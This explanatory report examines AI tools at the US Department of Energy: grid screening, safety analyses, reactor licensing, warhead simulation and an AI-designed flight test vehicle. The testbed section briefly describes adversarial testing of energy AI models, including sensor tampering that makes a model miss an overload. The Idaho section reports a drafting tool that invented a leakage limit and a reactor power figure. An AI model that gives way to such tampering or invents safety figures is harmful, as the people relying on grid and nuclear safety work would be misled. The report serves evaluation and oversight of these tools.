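If the formula is useless, the method checks every outage, which is slow but safe. In tests on three public grids, the method kept the share of dangerous outages among the skipped ones within the chosen limit and avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations. The same approach should work with a neural network, because the guarantee doesn't depend on what produces the quick scores.

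The guarantee covers only the overall rate, so the method could still miss a single catastrophic outage. A strict limit also needs a large sample. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the low-scoring outages are dangerous takes a random sample of 59, all of which must be safe. Showing that fewer than 1% are dangerous takes 299, again all safe. Manoharan therefore doesn't offer the method as a substitute for checking every outage where policy requires it.

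*Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* describes a method that generates a short list of outage combinations likely to be severe in the grid's current state, then checks them with the full equations. The operator chooses an acceptable probability of missing every severe case, which determines the number of checks. For example, if at least 5% of the generated cases are severe, 90 independent checks leave less than a 1% chance of finding none. However, finding one severe combination doesn't mean the operator has found them all.

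### Livermore's testbed for energy AI

In April 2026, the Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which the laboratory built to test AI models that help plan and run energy systems. Utilities and technology companies can upload a model and subject it to simulated attacks, according to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The tests estimate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how well it works when something else fails. Users can compare several models on the same tests.

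An attacker might alter a few sensor readings so that a model fails to detect an overload. A model that resists such tampering could still be inaccurate in an unusual heatwave, even when the data are sound, so a utility would need to test for both problems.

In July, DOE and Livermore added Stormbreaker, which tests language models and AI agents. Grid operators may soon have such agents. GridMind, another project in DOE's slides, lets an operator ask for a complex analysis in ordinary language, then coordinates agents that handle weather, outage risk and grid simulation. An agent like this could fail because of its instructions, its tools or its underlying model.

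Stormbreaker's users can change one of these parts at a time and measure the effect, or make a task harder until the agent fails, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). The second test is particularly helpful for operators, who need to know when to stop relying on a tool. DOE's announcements describe these methods but give no results for any model, so a utility can't yet tell from them which tools are safe to use.

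### PermitAI and environmental reviews

A new power line may also need an environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to consider the effects of major projects before approving them. With DOE funding, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has developed PermitAI, a set of tools to help agencies with these reviews.

PermitAI is built on a searchable collection of past reviews. *NEPATEC v2.0*, the report on the collection, put its size at about 120,000 documents from 60,000 projects and more than 60 agencies. By June 2026 the collection had grown to over 140,000 documents, according to PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). Language models helped extract details from the documents, but they have limitations at this task, according to the report on the collection.

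Reviewers use a tool called SearchNEPA to search the collection with plain-language questions. More than 200 federal reviewers were testing it in August 2025, according to PNNL (2025). A reviewer assessing a planned power line across a wetland could look up how earlier projects dealt with nesting birds. The reviewer could then check the answer against the original documents, which makes this one of the safer uses of a language model.

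Using AI to handle public comments is more sensitive. A large project can attract many comments, some of them now written with AI, and specialists have to sort and answer them. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) warns that if AI misconstrues or ignores people's concerns, agencies could face lawsuits and lose public trust. A tool that groups comments by theme could cause reviewers to miss a single unusual comment, such as a farmer's report of an unmapped spring, which may matter more than hundreds that repeat the same point.

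PNNL and OpenAI have also tested whether AI agents can draft parts of an environmental impact statement, the longest kind of review. Acharya, Lakha and colleagues used coding agents, which are designed to write software but can also search files and revise a document in steps. Their benchmark, DraftNEPABench, has 102 tasks that nineteen specialists, in fields from biology to law, created from published statements. For each task, an agent must find facts in several reference documents and write a section with citations that an expert can check.

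PNNL called the results promising and said that the systems still need human oversight, but its announcement gives no scores. OpenAI sells coding agents and one of its employees co-wrote the benchmark, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Because the tasks come from published statements, some of the finished text may have been in a model's training data, which would make the test easier than drafting a review of a new project.

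In conference slides, PNNL claims efficiency gains of "up to 50%" for federal specialists who use PermitAI. That figure is a best case, and it applies only to the specialists' work. If drafting takes six months of a three-year review, halving it would save three months. The rest may go on field surveys, consultation or disputes, where a drafting tool is little help.

### Drafting a reactor licence application

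DOE hopes for similar savings in reactor licensing. It can authorise some demonstration reactors itself, but a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, to sell power from a commercial reactor. The two processes require different documents, so a developer that has written a safety analysis for DOE has to rework it for the NRC.

In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool had done part of this conversion. The tool, Gordian, is made by the company Everstar and runs on Microsoft's cloud service. It was given a preliminary safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, which uses gas instead of water to carry heat out of the core. Gordian matched the analysis to the NRC's requirements and produced a 208-page document, which Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) identified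 as chapter 5 of a licence application. The tool also listed information missing from the original analysis.

Gordian took one day, and DOE estimates that a team of people would normally need four to six weeks. An expert then checked the document for accuracy, omissions, consistency and writing. DOE reported that the document showed "quality, rigor, and depth", but didn't name the expert or say how many errors there were. The team was still developing a scoring system for Gordian's work, so the time saved is the only figure DOE reported from the test.

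Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the one day covers only the drafting. At ten pages an hour, an expert would need about 21 hours to read 208 pages, and longer to trace the claims back to the original analysis. DOE didn't report how long the check took. A fair comparison would count the hours people spent on each version until it was ready to submit.

The task was also easier than writing a safety analysis from scratch, because engineers had already identified the hazards and Gordian had to reorganise their work. If they had missed a hazard, a perfect conversion would have left it out too. Tools that draft the analysis, including those that NNSA wants for weapons sites, need a stricter test.

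DOE's announcement doesn't list the NRC as a partner in the demonstration or include any NRC comment on the document. DOE wants a second AI agent to compare future drafts with the NRC's guidance before submission. That could catch missing sections with little effort, but an agent built on a similar model might make the same mistakes as the first. An independent expert could plant errors in some drafts and measure how many the agent and the human checkers find.

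DOE also cites a study by its National Reactor Innovation Center, which found that AI could cut both drafting time and the NRC's review time by as much as half. The Gordian test provides some support for the estimate of drafting time. Review time depends on the NRC's staff, who may need longer if easier drafting leads companies to submit longer applications.

### More autonomous reactors

DOE has also said it wants more autonomous reactors, in which software would do some of the work of human operators. This is a much larger step than using software to draft documents, because an error could affect the reactor before anyone reviews it.

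The Department of Energy is already pursuing AI control of particle accelerators, which physicists use to study matter. Its slides set a goal of "AI-assisted-to-fully-autonomous" operation, with automatic recovery from faults. Accelerators are a reasonable place to start because operators can usually switch off the beam and lose only some research time, whereas a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and still needs cooling.

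The NRC's long-standing rules for commercial plants allow only licensed operators to handle the controls, so a company that wanted software to run its reactor would need the NRC to accept a different arrangement. DOE could first gather evidence on demonstration reactors that it authorises itself. For example, it could let the software recommend actions while licensed operators remain in control, and record every case in which the operators disagree.

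## AI in writing nuclear safety analyses

Before workers can handle plutonium at a weapons site, the contractor that runs the site must document how accidents could happen and what would prevent them. According to an IT official, large safety and risk documents for nuclear weapons work take three to five years to prepare at Lawrence Livermore, and the lab hopes to use AI to cut that to 18 months.

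The official was describing an aim, and Livermore doesn't appear to have published a result that matches it. The closest is a project that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) described in its annual report for fiscal year 2025. Staff are using AI to "reason across" the 1,400-page safety analysis for the Superblock, where the laboratory works with plutonium. The laboratory expects the project to make the analysis's contents easier to track, update and link.

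The annual report gives no figure for the time the AI has saved. It mentions a saving of about 5,300 staff hours a year at the Superblock, but this comes from a change in operating procedures that staff found while examining whether some programmes could be exempt from certain DOE requirements. The project also involves managing an existing analysis rather than writing a new one, so it doesn't yet test the 18-month aim.

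### How engineers would analyse a storeroom fire

How much detail the main document, called a documented safety analysis, needs depends partly on how bad an accident could be. DOE puts a nuclear facility in hazard category 1 if an accident could have significant consequences beyond the site, category 2 if they could be significant within the site, and category 3 if they would be significant only close by. These definitions appear in a DOE list, *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Livermore, CA) Safety Basis Report* (2013).

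Suppose a contractor wants to store drums of used gloves and rags, slightly contaminated with radioactive material, in an ordinary room. The analysis would go roughly as follows, with invented numbers:

1. **Hazards.** Engineers list everything in the room that could cause harm or start an accident. The list includes the contaminated waste, but also the wiring, the cardboard packaging and the battery of the forklift that moves the drums.
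2. **Accident scenarios.** They turn the hazards into sequences of events. For example, the battery catches fire, the flames reach the drums and smoke carries contamination into the corridor.
3. **Likelihood.** If a fire starts once every 100 years on average, and the sprinklers fail to control one fire in 50, a large fire will happen about once every 5,000 years.
4. **Consequence.** They estimate how much radioactive material would escape, then the radiation dose to workers and people nearby.
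5. **Controls.** They choose measures to prevent the fire or limit its effects, such as sprinklers, metal drums, a limit on the number of drums and a ban on charging batteries in the room. The most important controls become binding conditions of operation.
6. **Independent review.** Specialists who didn't write the analysis check its assumptions and calculations.
7. **Government approval.** Federal officials review the analysis, ask for changes if necessary and decide whether to approve it.

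The estimate in step 4 is a multiplication:

material released = material in the room × share the fire affects × share that becomes airborne × share small enough to inhale × share that leaves the building

If the room contains 10 units of radioactive material, the fire affects 20% of it, 0.05% of the affected material becomes airborne, all of the airborne material is small enough to inhale, and half of it leaves the building, the release is 10 × 0.2 × 0.0005 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.0005 units. An error in any of these numbers changes the result by the same factor, so if someone types 0.5% instead of 0.05%, the estimated release is ten times too high.

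The steps also depend on one another. If the contractor later doubles the number of drums, the possible release doubles, and the room may need stronger controls. Engineers then have to find every page that relied on the old number. This is slow work in a 1,400-page analysis, and it's one of the better reasons to try AI.

### The law and recent changes to DOE's requirements

DOE's nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR Part 830, is the legal basis for these analyses. Its Subpart B requires contractors to analyse the hazards of category 1 to 3 facilities, set controls, obtain DOE's approval and keep the analysis up to date.

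Work on nuclear explosives also goes through a nuclear explosive safety study, in which specialists deliberate and write a report. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2019), an independent federal agency that reviews safety at DOE's weapons sites, complained that NNSA had excluded its staff from the deliberations since March 2018. NNSA revised its directive on evaluating nuclear explosive safety in April 2025 and accepted most of the Board staff's suggestions, according to a letter of 17 March 2026 from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026).

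The March letter also describes several changes that worry the Board more. In December 2024, DOE removed the requirements for safety software from its quality assurance order and stopped requiring contractors to use NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities. The Board warned that this could make safety controls less reliable. It's unclear whether the old software requirements would have covered a language model that only drafts text, but they would have been a natural starting point for rules on one. DOE may eventually get a replacement, since its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) gives the department's AI Governance Board the task of encouraging industry bodies to develop "Nuclear Quality standards for AI".

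Other reforms have stalled or gone against the Board's advice. DOE had promised a new order on safety analyses, but progress "slowed to a halt" in 2025. In December 2025, NNSA cancelled two directives on headquarters reviews of nuclear safety, which had taken place every two years for nearly two decades. DOE added expiry provisions to several of its regulations in May 2026.

DOE is also reconsidering up to 80 of its orders in an initiative called Project Velocity, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Chronicles Concerns Regarding Lack of Access* (2026). The group, which campaigns against expanding plutonium work, quotes DOE's purpose as "to remove barriers to execution". The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises attempts to build civil and military nuclear facilities faster by lowering long-established safety standards.

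Some delays may well come from requirements that add little safety. But faster writing and weaker requirements would both reduce the time needed to prepare an analysis, so a shorter preparation time at Livermore wouldn't by itself show that AI had worked.

### Where a language model can help

A language model could be useful at every step of the storeroom analysis, and could introduce a different error at each one.

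| Step | Possible help | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Search old analyses and inspection records for similar rooms | Omits a hazard that nobody has written down |
| Scenarios | Suggest sequences of events | Misses an event that causes two failures at once |
| Likelihood | Find failure rates in maintenance records | Uses the rate for another type of sprinkler |
| Consequence | Find standard values and compare figures between chapters | Uses an outdated value or misreads a table |
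| Controls | Check that every scenario has a control | Describes equipment the building doesn't have |
| Independent review | Trace claims to their sources | Invents a reference, or accepts one that doesn't support the claim |
| Approval | Draft answers to officials' questions | Treats an open problem as solved |

Outdated figures are a particular danger while DOE is changing its rules. The handbook that gives standard values for the share of material that becomes airborne has been under revision since 2021. At Los Alamos, an NNSA official said in January 2026 that the limit on a worker's annual radiation dose had risen from 1 rem to 5 rem, according to the Los Alamos Study Group. An AI model using older documents could give the wrong limit and cite a real source for it.

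*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Idaho National Laboratory, another DOE laboratory, that produced some of these errors. The researchers used a Microsoft tool to draft one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis, which describes a facility's design before construction is finished. The facility was a real test building, but the small gas-cooled reactor inside it was hypothetical. The tool split the engineering documents into short passages, retrieved the ones that seemed relevant to each section, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to write the text.

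The design documents limited leakage from the building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a given test pressure. The tool gave this limit as 10,500, which appeared in none of the sources. It also described emergency cooling and boric acid systems that belong to other types of reactor, and gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the building can only host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. Some sections still contained instructions from the prompts or pieces of conversation between the tool's AI agents.

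Sinha Roy and colleagues gave the same prompt for one section to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both got the leakage limit right. Claude scored an average of 5 out of 5 for accuracy, technical detail, completeness and citations, compared with 3.3 for GPT-5.2 and 2.5 for the Microsoft tool, which used GPT-4o. The comparison was small, but it suggests that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, caused many of the problems. The team had to use it because the government cloud service had not yet approved newer models. Weapons laboratories could face the same delay, so their staff may not be able to use the commercial models that produce the best results.

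The researchers also varied how closely a passage had to match the prompt before the tool would use it. With a loose threshold, the draft included plausible features that weren't clearly in the documents, such as a second control centre. With the strictest threshold, it omitted real details, including the wind and snow loads on the building. A stricter threshold can therefore reduce invention but increase omissions, which is a problem for a safety analysis because a reviewer will notice an invented control centre more easily than a missing snow load.

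Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter said it was incomplete but estimated that it would cut the time needed to write the analysis by about half. No one checked this estimate by timing the analysts as they finished the chapter. DOE's test of AI on a reactor licence application had a similar outcome. According to Nuclear News, an expert compared the result to a "Revision 0 document", or first version.

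The Idaho trial has the same basic limit as the licence test, because engineers had already identified the hazards. The chapter described the facility in general terms and summarised its safety case, and the tool's reference documents included an evaluation of the hazards. The result provides little evidence about whether AI can find accidents that engineers haven't thought of.

### Why missing scenarios are hard to catch

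Suppose an AI draft of the storeroom analysis lists the sprinkler inspections as weekly, when staff do them monthly. A reviewer can check the inspection log and correct the sentence.

A draft safety analysis can be accurate in every sentence and still omit a scenario, such as an earthquake that starts a fire and breaks the sprinkler pipes. Checking each sentence won't reveal the omission, so the reviewer has to think of the scenario independently. A long, well-organised list of other scenarios may make that less likely by giving the impression that the analysis is already thorough.

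The omission also makes the estimate of one large fire every 5,000 years wrong, because that figure was calculated as if sprinkler failures were unrelated to the cause of the fire. If an earthquake strong enough to start a fire and disable the sprinklers happens once every 1,000 years, earthquakes alone will cause large fires five times as often as estimated.

This kind of accident is a concern at DOE sites. A fire caused by an earthquake is one of the accidents that could harm nearby workers at the Savannah River tritium facilities in South Carolina. (Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen.) In 2023, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board asked for annual reports on safety improvements at the facilities. DOE missed the April 2026 deadline for that year's report, according to a letter of 29 April from the Board (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

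Checking the draft with a second AI takes little effort, but it may not help much if both use the same model. Suppose the first AI misses 10 of the 100 scenarios that matter. A checker that also misses 10%, but for unrelated reasons, would leave about one undetected, while one that misses the same scenarios would leave all ten and might also report that the list was complete. Two copies of a model were trained on the same text, so they are likely to miss at least some of the same scenarios.

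The Idaho tool's review agent ran on the same model as its drafting agent, and the errors still got through. A shared blind spot may explain this, but so may the fact that the agents sometimes ran out of turns before finishing and the tool's check of the whole document wasn't working. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5.2's draft omitted the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, while Claude's described it in detail, so anyone comparing the two drafts would have seen the gap.

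A different model is therefore a better checker than a second copy of the same one, although models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. Engineers could provide a stronger check by walking through the building and writing their own list of scenarios before they see the AI's. This would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, but would make them less prone to automation bias.

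An official at Oak Ridge, DOE's site in Tennessee, has also insisted on verification, citing the more routine example of procurement. Purchasing mistakes can be expensive, but many become obvious when the wrong item arrives. A scenario missing from a safety analysis may stay hidden until the accident happens, so finding it requires a more deliberate search.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

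DOE both operates its weapons facilities and regulates their safety. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to give the Secretary of Energy independent advice. The Board can make formal recommendations, require reports from DOE and investigate complaints from workers, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026). It bases inspectors at five sites, and DOE typically gives it more than 3,000 documents a year. Its remit doesn't cover naval reactors or the transport of nuclear explosives.

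The Board can't order DOE to change a safety analysis or stop a facility from operating. Exchange Monitor, a trade publication on the nuclear weapons complex, has reported that DOE may reject the Board's recommendations but has to respond publicly. If the Board's staff found that an AI-drafted analysis had missed a scenario, they could explain the problem to DOE and Congress, but DOE would decide what to do.

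The law provides for five members on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), all experts in nuclear safety, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The Board needs at least three members for a quorum. It fell to two in early 2025, when Joyce Connery retired, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Thomas Summers left in October 2025, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Lee was still signing the Board's letters alone in July 2026.

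After a year without a quorum, the Board loses the power to issue formal recommendations and can offer only non-binding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported, citing GAO. DOE never had to follow the recommendations, so the Board has mainly lost a way to force a public answer. Before he left, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from DOE, according to Exchange Monitor. But DOE has ignored several of these requirements. Some DOE officials have argued that the missing quorum excuses them, and the Board replies that DOE's duty to cooperate doesn't depend on how many members the Board has.

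The Board's loss of access to information may be more serious. In a report to Congress on 10 July 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) listed eight requests that DOE had explicitly refused in the first half of the year, and called its difficulties the most significant in its history. NNSA stopped the Board's staff from listening to its regular safety calls with the sites, and redacted reports from the Nevada site where it conducts plutonium experiments. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, NNSA permanently exempted two projects from requirements of Subpart B but refused to show the Board the technical reviews behind its decision. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still lacked full access in Nevada in November.

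NNSA has argued that some of the material is internal or concerns facilities outside the remit of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Board replied in its April letter that the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. It reads the law as letting the Secretary refuse only people who lack a security clearance or don't need the information for their duties. The Board's position seems closer to the wording of the law, which lets the Board decide what is necessary.

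The dispute matters for AI because omissions are hard to spot by reading a finished safety analysis. The Board's staff are more likely to discover a missing scenario by listening to a site's managers discuss a recent fault or by searching the site's databases, and NNSA has withdrawn these kinds of access.

### What British, Canadian and US regulators have said

In September 2024, three civil nuclear regulators, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, set out joint principles for AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). These were the first principles on AI that nuclear regulators from different countries had produced together, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024).

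The regulators classify an AI system by how much its failure could affect safety and how independently it acts. They want the closest attention where failure could be serious, and they distinguish systems whose output people can check before using it from systems that act too quickly for that. A tool that drafts safety analyses seems to belong to the group whose output can be checked but whose failure could be serious. For this group, which includes tools that help design safety systems, the regulators call for "a robust verification process" because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety.

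They also warn that an apparently harmless use of AI can create risks indirectly. In their example, an AI recommends less maintenance on a power plant's turbine, so the turbine stops unexpectedly more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts extra demands on its safety systems. Livermore's project could also create risks indirectly if engineers came to rely on the AI to find every page affected by a change and stopped looking for pages it had missed.

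Another principle is to use the simplest technology that will do the job. If engineers store the information in a structured form, ordinary software can check that every scenario has a control, that every cited document exists and that a number is the same in every chapter. Unlike a language model, it would give the same answer each time. The laboratories could then keep language models for tasks that need them, such as searching decades of inconsistently worded inspection reports.

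The three regulators state that their paper sets no requirements and is not formal guidance, and each will make its own decisions about particular systems. DOE regulates its own weapons facilities, so it would have to adopt the principles itself.

It would also need a way to measure whether a drafting tool meets them. Sinha Roy and colleagues found no objective standard for judging AI-written nuclear documents, and proposed one that would cover invented statements, writing quality and the accuracy of references. Such a standard should also count missing accident scenarios. DOE could test for these by giving a model only the design documents for an existing facility, then comparing the model's list of accidents with the list in the approved analysis and the faults staff have recorded since.

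## AI in warhead simulation, design and certification

The US weapons laboratories are starting to use AI in both warhead simulation and design. They can't check an AI model's estimate of how a warhead would perform as directly as an engineer can check an AI-drafted safety analysis by walking through the building, because the United States hasn't exploded a warhead since 1992.

### Judging a warhead without exploding it

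The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped, and scientists still use the measurements. They also run new experiments, each of which reproduces part of what happens in a detonation. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) describes three kinds:

- In hydrodynamic experiments, scientists put materials that stand in for plutonium under so much pressure that they flow like liquids.
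- In subcritical experiments, they compress real plutonium with high explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.
- In high energy density experiments, they use lasers and other machines to create the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion in a laboratory.

Scientists use these experiments, none of which reproduces a whole detonation, to check the computer codes that simulate one. Technicians also take some warheads apart each year to look for signs of ageing, and the military flies dummy warheads to see whether the non-nuclear parts survive the flight.

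The evidence is used in a yearly assessment that federal law requires. The directors of the three weapons laboratories report on the safety, reliability and performance of each type of warhead, and on whether the country needs an explosive test to resolve a problem. Each laboratory must also have a "red team" of experts challenge its conclusions. The head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces, reports separately. The reports go to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, then to the President and Congress.

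Before a new or modified warhead enters the stockpile, the laboratories certify that it meets the military's requirements. This certification and the annual assessments that follow it depend heavily on simulation, so an error in a simulation could affect all of them.

### Margin and uncertainty

The laboratories decide whether a warhead is good enough by comparing two numbers, a method they call quantification of margins and uncertainties. The margin, M, is the distance between the expected performance and the point of failure. The uncertainty, U, combines everything that could make the expected performance wrong, such as measurement errors, small differences between manufactured parts and approximations in the code.

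Suppose a part must produce at least 90 units of output to work, and a simulation predicts 100. The margin, M, is then 10. If the uncertainty, U, is 4, the real output should be between 96 and 104, and M/U is 2.5. At a ratio of 1, the low end of the range would equal the required minimum. The laboratories want a ratio above 1 because U is itself an estimate.

Now suppose that the staff replace the slow simulation with a surrogate model, and the surrogate's predictions differ from the simulation's by up to 3 units. If that error is independent of the others, the two partly cancel out on average, and the usual way to combine them is to add their squares:

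U = √(4² + 3²) = 5

M/U falls to 10 ÷ 5 = 2. The part is exactly as good as before, but the staff know less about it.

| Case (invented numbers) | M | U | M/U |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full simulation | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Surrogate with an independent error of 3 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Surrogate with an error of 3 in the same direction as the others | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Surrogate with an independent error of 8 on an unfamiliar design | 10 | 8.9 | 1.1 |

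In the third case, something pushes both errors the same way, so they add up in full. The fourth case is a particular danger in design work, where engineers may use a surrogate on shapes or materials unlike any in its training data. An average error taken from familiar designs would then make the ratio look much safer than it is.

Surrogates can also improve the estimate of U. Staff work it out partly by varying uncertain inputs, such as the strength of a material, and seeing how much the result changes. If each full simulation takes ten hours, 5,000 of them would take almost six years one after another. A surrogate that takes one second per case would finish in under an hour and a half, after being trained on perhaps 200 full simulations. The laboratories' computers can run many simulations at once, but a surrogate still saves a lot of time. A team that could previously run only a few dozen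 simulations might find an unlucky combination of inputs that it would otherwise have missed.

### Errors that a surrogate inherits

A surrogate trained only on simulations can't correct the simulations' mistakes. Suppose the real output of the part is 94, but the code predicts 100 because it handles some of the physics badly. The real margin is 4 instead of 10, and U should have been larger than 4. A surrogate trained on the code will also predict about 100. It will closely match the full simulation when staff compare the two, and training it on another million simulated cases will bring it closer to 100, not to 94. Livermore's model of toxic plumes in cities has the same weakness, but scientists can test that model by releasing a harmless gas in a real street and measuring where it goes.

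Scientists need measurements to correct the code. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025), a paper on Livermore's fusion research, describes a cycle in which scientists take measurements at extreme conditions, use them to improve their models, then use the models to plan new experiments. It distinguishes two sources of uncertainty that slow progress: random variation between experiments, and a lack of knowledge about the physics, which better measurements can reduce.

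This cycle has produced one notable success for AI. In 2022, scientists at Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which fires lasers at tiny fuel capsules, got more fusion energy out of a capsule than the lasers had delivered to it. An AI-driven model had predicted the result days earlier, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Topic: SI/ML* page. A single correct prediction is modest evidence, but the scientists could test it within days and have since run more experiments. Nobody plans to test an AI model's predictions about a warhead by exploding one.

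Engineers can take real measurements of other parts of a warhead's flight. The W93, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, is the first new US nuclear weapon to be developed in nearly 30 years. Engineers launched a sounding rocket, a small research rocket, to measure how much a vehicle vibrates as it re-enters the atmosphere. They are using the data to improve their simulations before settling the design of the non-nuclear components, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*. A surrogate trained on the improved simulations would also benefit.

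Training AI directly on data from the old nuclear tests would avoid some of the simulations' errors, but the thousand or so tests, spread over many designs and several decades of changing instruments, provide too little data for machine learning. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has been working on this problem since at least 2019, when it formed the Vidya project to bring together several machine-learning efforts for the stockpile. The laboratory says the project's aims include learning from sparse data, building known physics into the models and making their results easier to validate and explain. Building in the physics should help by ruling out results that violate known laws, such as the conservation of energy, but it doesn't help where the physicists themselves are unsure.

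### How much AI the laboratories use now

Simulations seem to have sped up recently mostly because of a faster computer. El Capitan, the supercomputer that Livermore shares with Los Alamos and Sandia, moved to classified work in 2025. It is about 20 times as fast as the machine it replaced, according to Brad Wallin, Livermore's deputy director for strategic deterrence, in SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*. Designers can now run and revise three-dimensional simulations much more quickly. Wallin said that AI wasn't the reason for buying El Capitan and that using the machine to explore AI is "something we're just jumping into now".

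That is more cautious than DOE's claim that surrogates are already speeding up stockpile simulations dramatically. Both could be true, because surrogates are an older technique than the language models and agents that interest the laboratories today. But outsiders can't tell how much of the reported speedup comes from AI.

DOE also wants "digital twins" of existing weapons, each a computer model of a particular weapon that staff keep up to date with measurements from the real one. The models would predict how a warhead's parts age. This seems a better use of AI than designing new weapons, because technicians can open some of the warheads and check the predictions. Those checks would still not show how an aged part behaves in a detonation.

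Agents could save time earlier, when scientists set up a simulation. Livermore's Multi-Agent Design Assistant, which the laboratory's researchers have used for fusion, turns a request in ordinary language into the full set of input files for a physics simulation. Preparing these files by hand is slow and requires expertise. But if the agent's files don't match what the scientist meant, the code will correctly simulate the wrong problem, and a scientist who looks only at the result may not notice.

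### Aires Tide, an AI-designed test vehicle

The most advanced work the laboratories have made public is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped flight test vehicle 11 feet long. It is designed to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. Brandon Williams, the administrator of NNSA, described the project in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, an article published in September 2026.

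The design process, as Williams described it in War on the Rocks, went as follows:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers gave the computer the specifications for the vehicle and the payloads it would carry.
2. **Options.** The process produced thousands of initial designs. The AI was a commercial model that an industry team had spent most of a year installing on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer.
3. **First cut.** Simulations on El Capitan narrowed down the options.
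4. **Refinement.** The engineers and the AI model revised the remaining designs again and again.
5. **Selection.** People chose the final design and checked that it met the original requirements.
6. **Printing.** A 3D printer in Albuquerque made the body out of metal.

Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained the refinement stage in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. His team connected the AI to the simulation tools engineers already used. An engineer might want a structure that holds the payload in place but doesn't heat up as the vehicle passes through the atmosphere. The AI would run simulations of different structures, compare the results and offer several options. Engineers normally set up each simulation by hand, which Turner said could take up nearly all their time.

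The team also used AI to decide where to put components such as sensors. The engineers set the requirements, took part in the revisions and made the final choice, so Williams's statement that the vehicle's "principal designer was another machine" gives them too little credit.

The printer spread a thin layer of nickel-chromium alloy powder, fused it with lasers, then added the next layer. To save time, the team printed the body as seven nested rings. The whole print was only 18 inches high and took less than six days. Workers then separated the rings and stacked them into the full cone. Commercial firms the team approached couldn't print the body at the size and speed the team needed, according to SIGNAL Media.

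### Has it flown?

Smaller versions of the vehicle have flown. NNSA (2026) announced in June that scientists had conducted two successful flight tests in May, dropping "the vehicle" from 32,000 feet over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Sandia's more specific account describes the vehicle tested on 19 May as a half-scale version. Turner and his colleague Patrick Hylton told SIGNAL Media that both vehicles were smaller versions and that a high-altitude balloon carried them up. The researchers recovered one of the two. There is no public record of a flight by the 11-foot version, which NNSA displayed at the National Mall in Washington from 25 June.

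The drops tested whether the vehicle fell stably and whether its sensors and radio link worked, but they couldn't expose it to anything close to the heat of re-entry. Even without air resistance, an object dropped from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres per second, while a long-range missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000. At that speed, each kilogram has about 250 times as much kinetic energy, much of which turns into heat. The AI helped optimise the design for heat, and that part of its work has been tested only in simulation, unless NNSA has run tests it hasn't announced.

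NNSA could easily correct this by launching the full-size vehicle on a rocket. If the vehicle broke up, the engineers would learn that their simulations were wrong and would have lost one fairly cheap vehicle.

### The claimed savings

NNSA and its officials have given several figures for the time and money that Aires Tide saved, and the figures don't quite match.

| Source | Claim | Compared with |
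|---|---|---|
| NNSA | 15 times cheaper and seven times faster | "Traditional manufacturing" |
| Sandia National Laboratories | Five months to design, build and test several vehicles | About two years |
| Williams | "Perhaps a tenfold reduction" in cost per flight test | Test vehicles that cost $1–2 million each |

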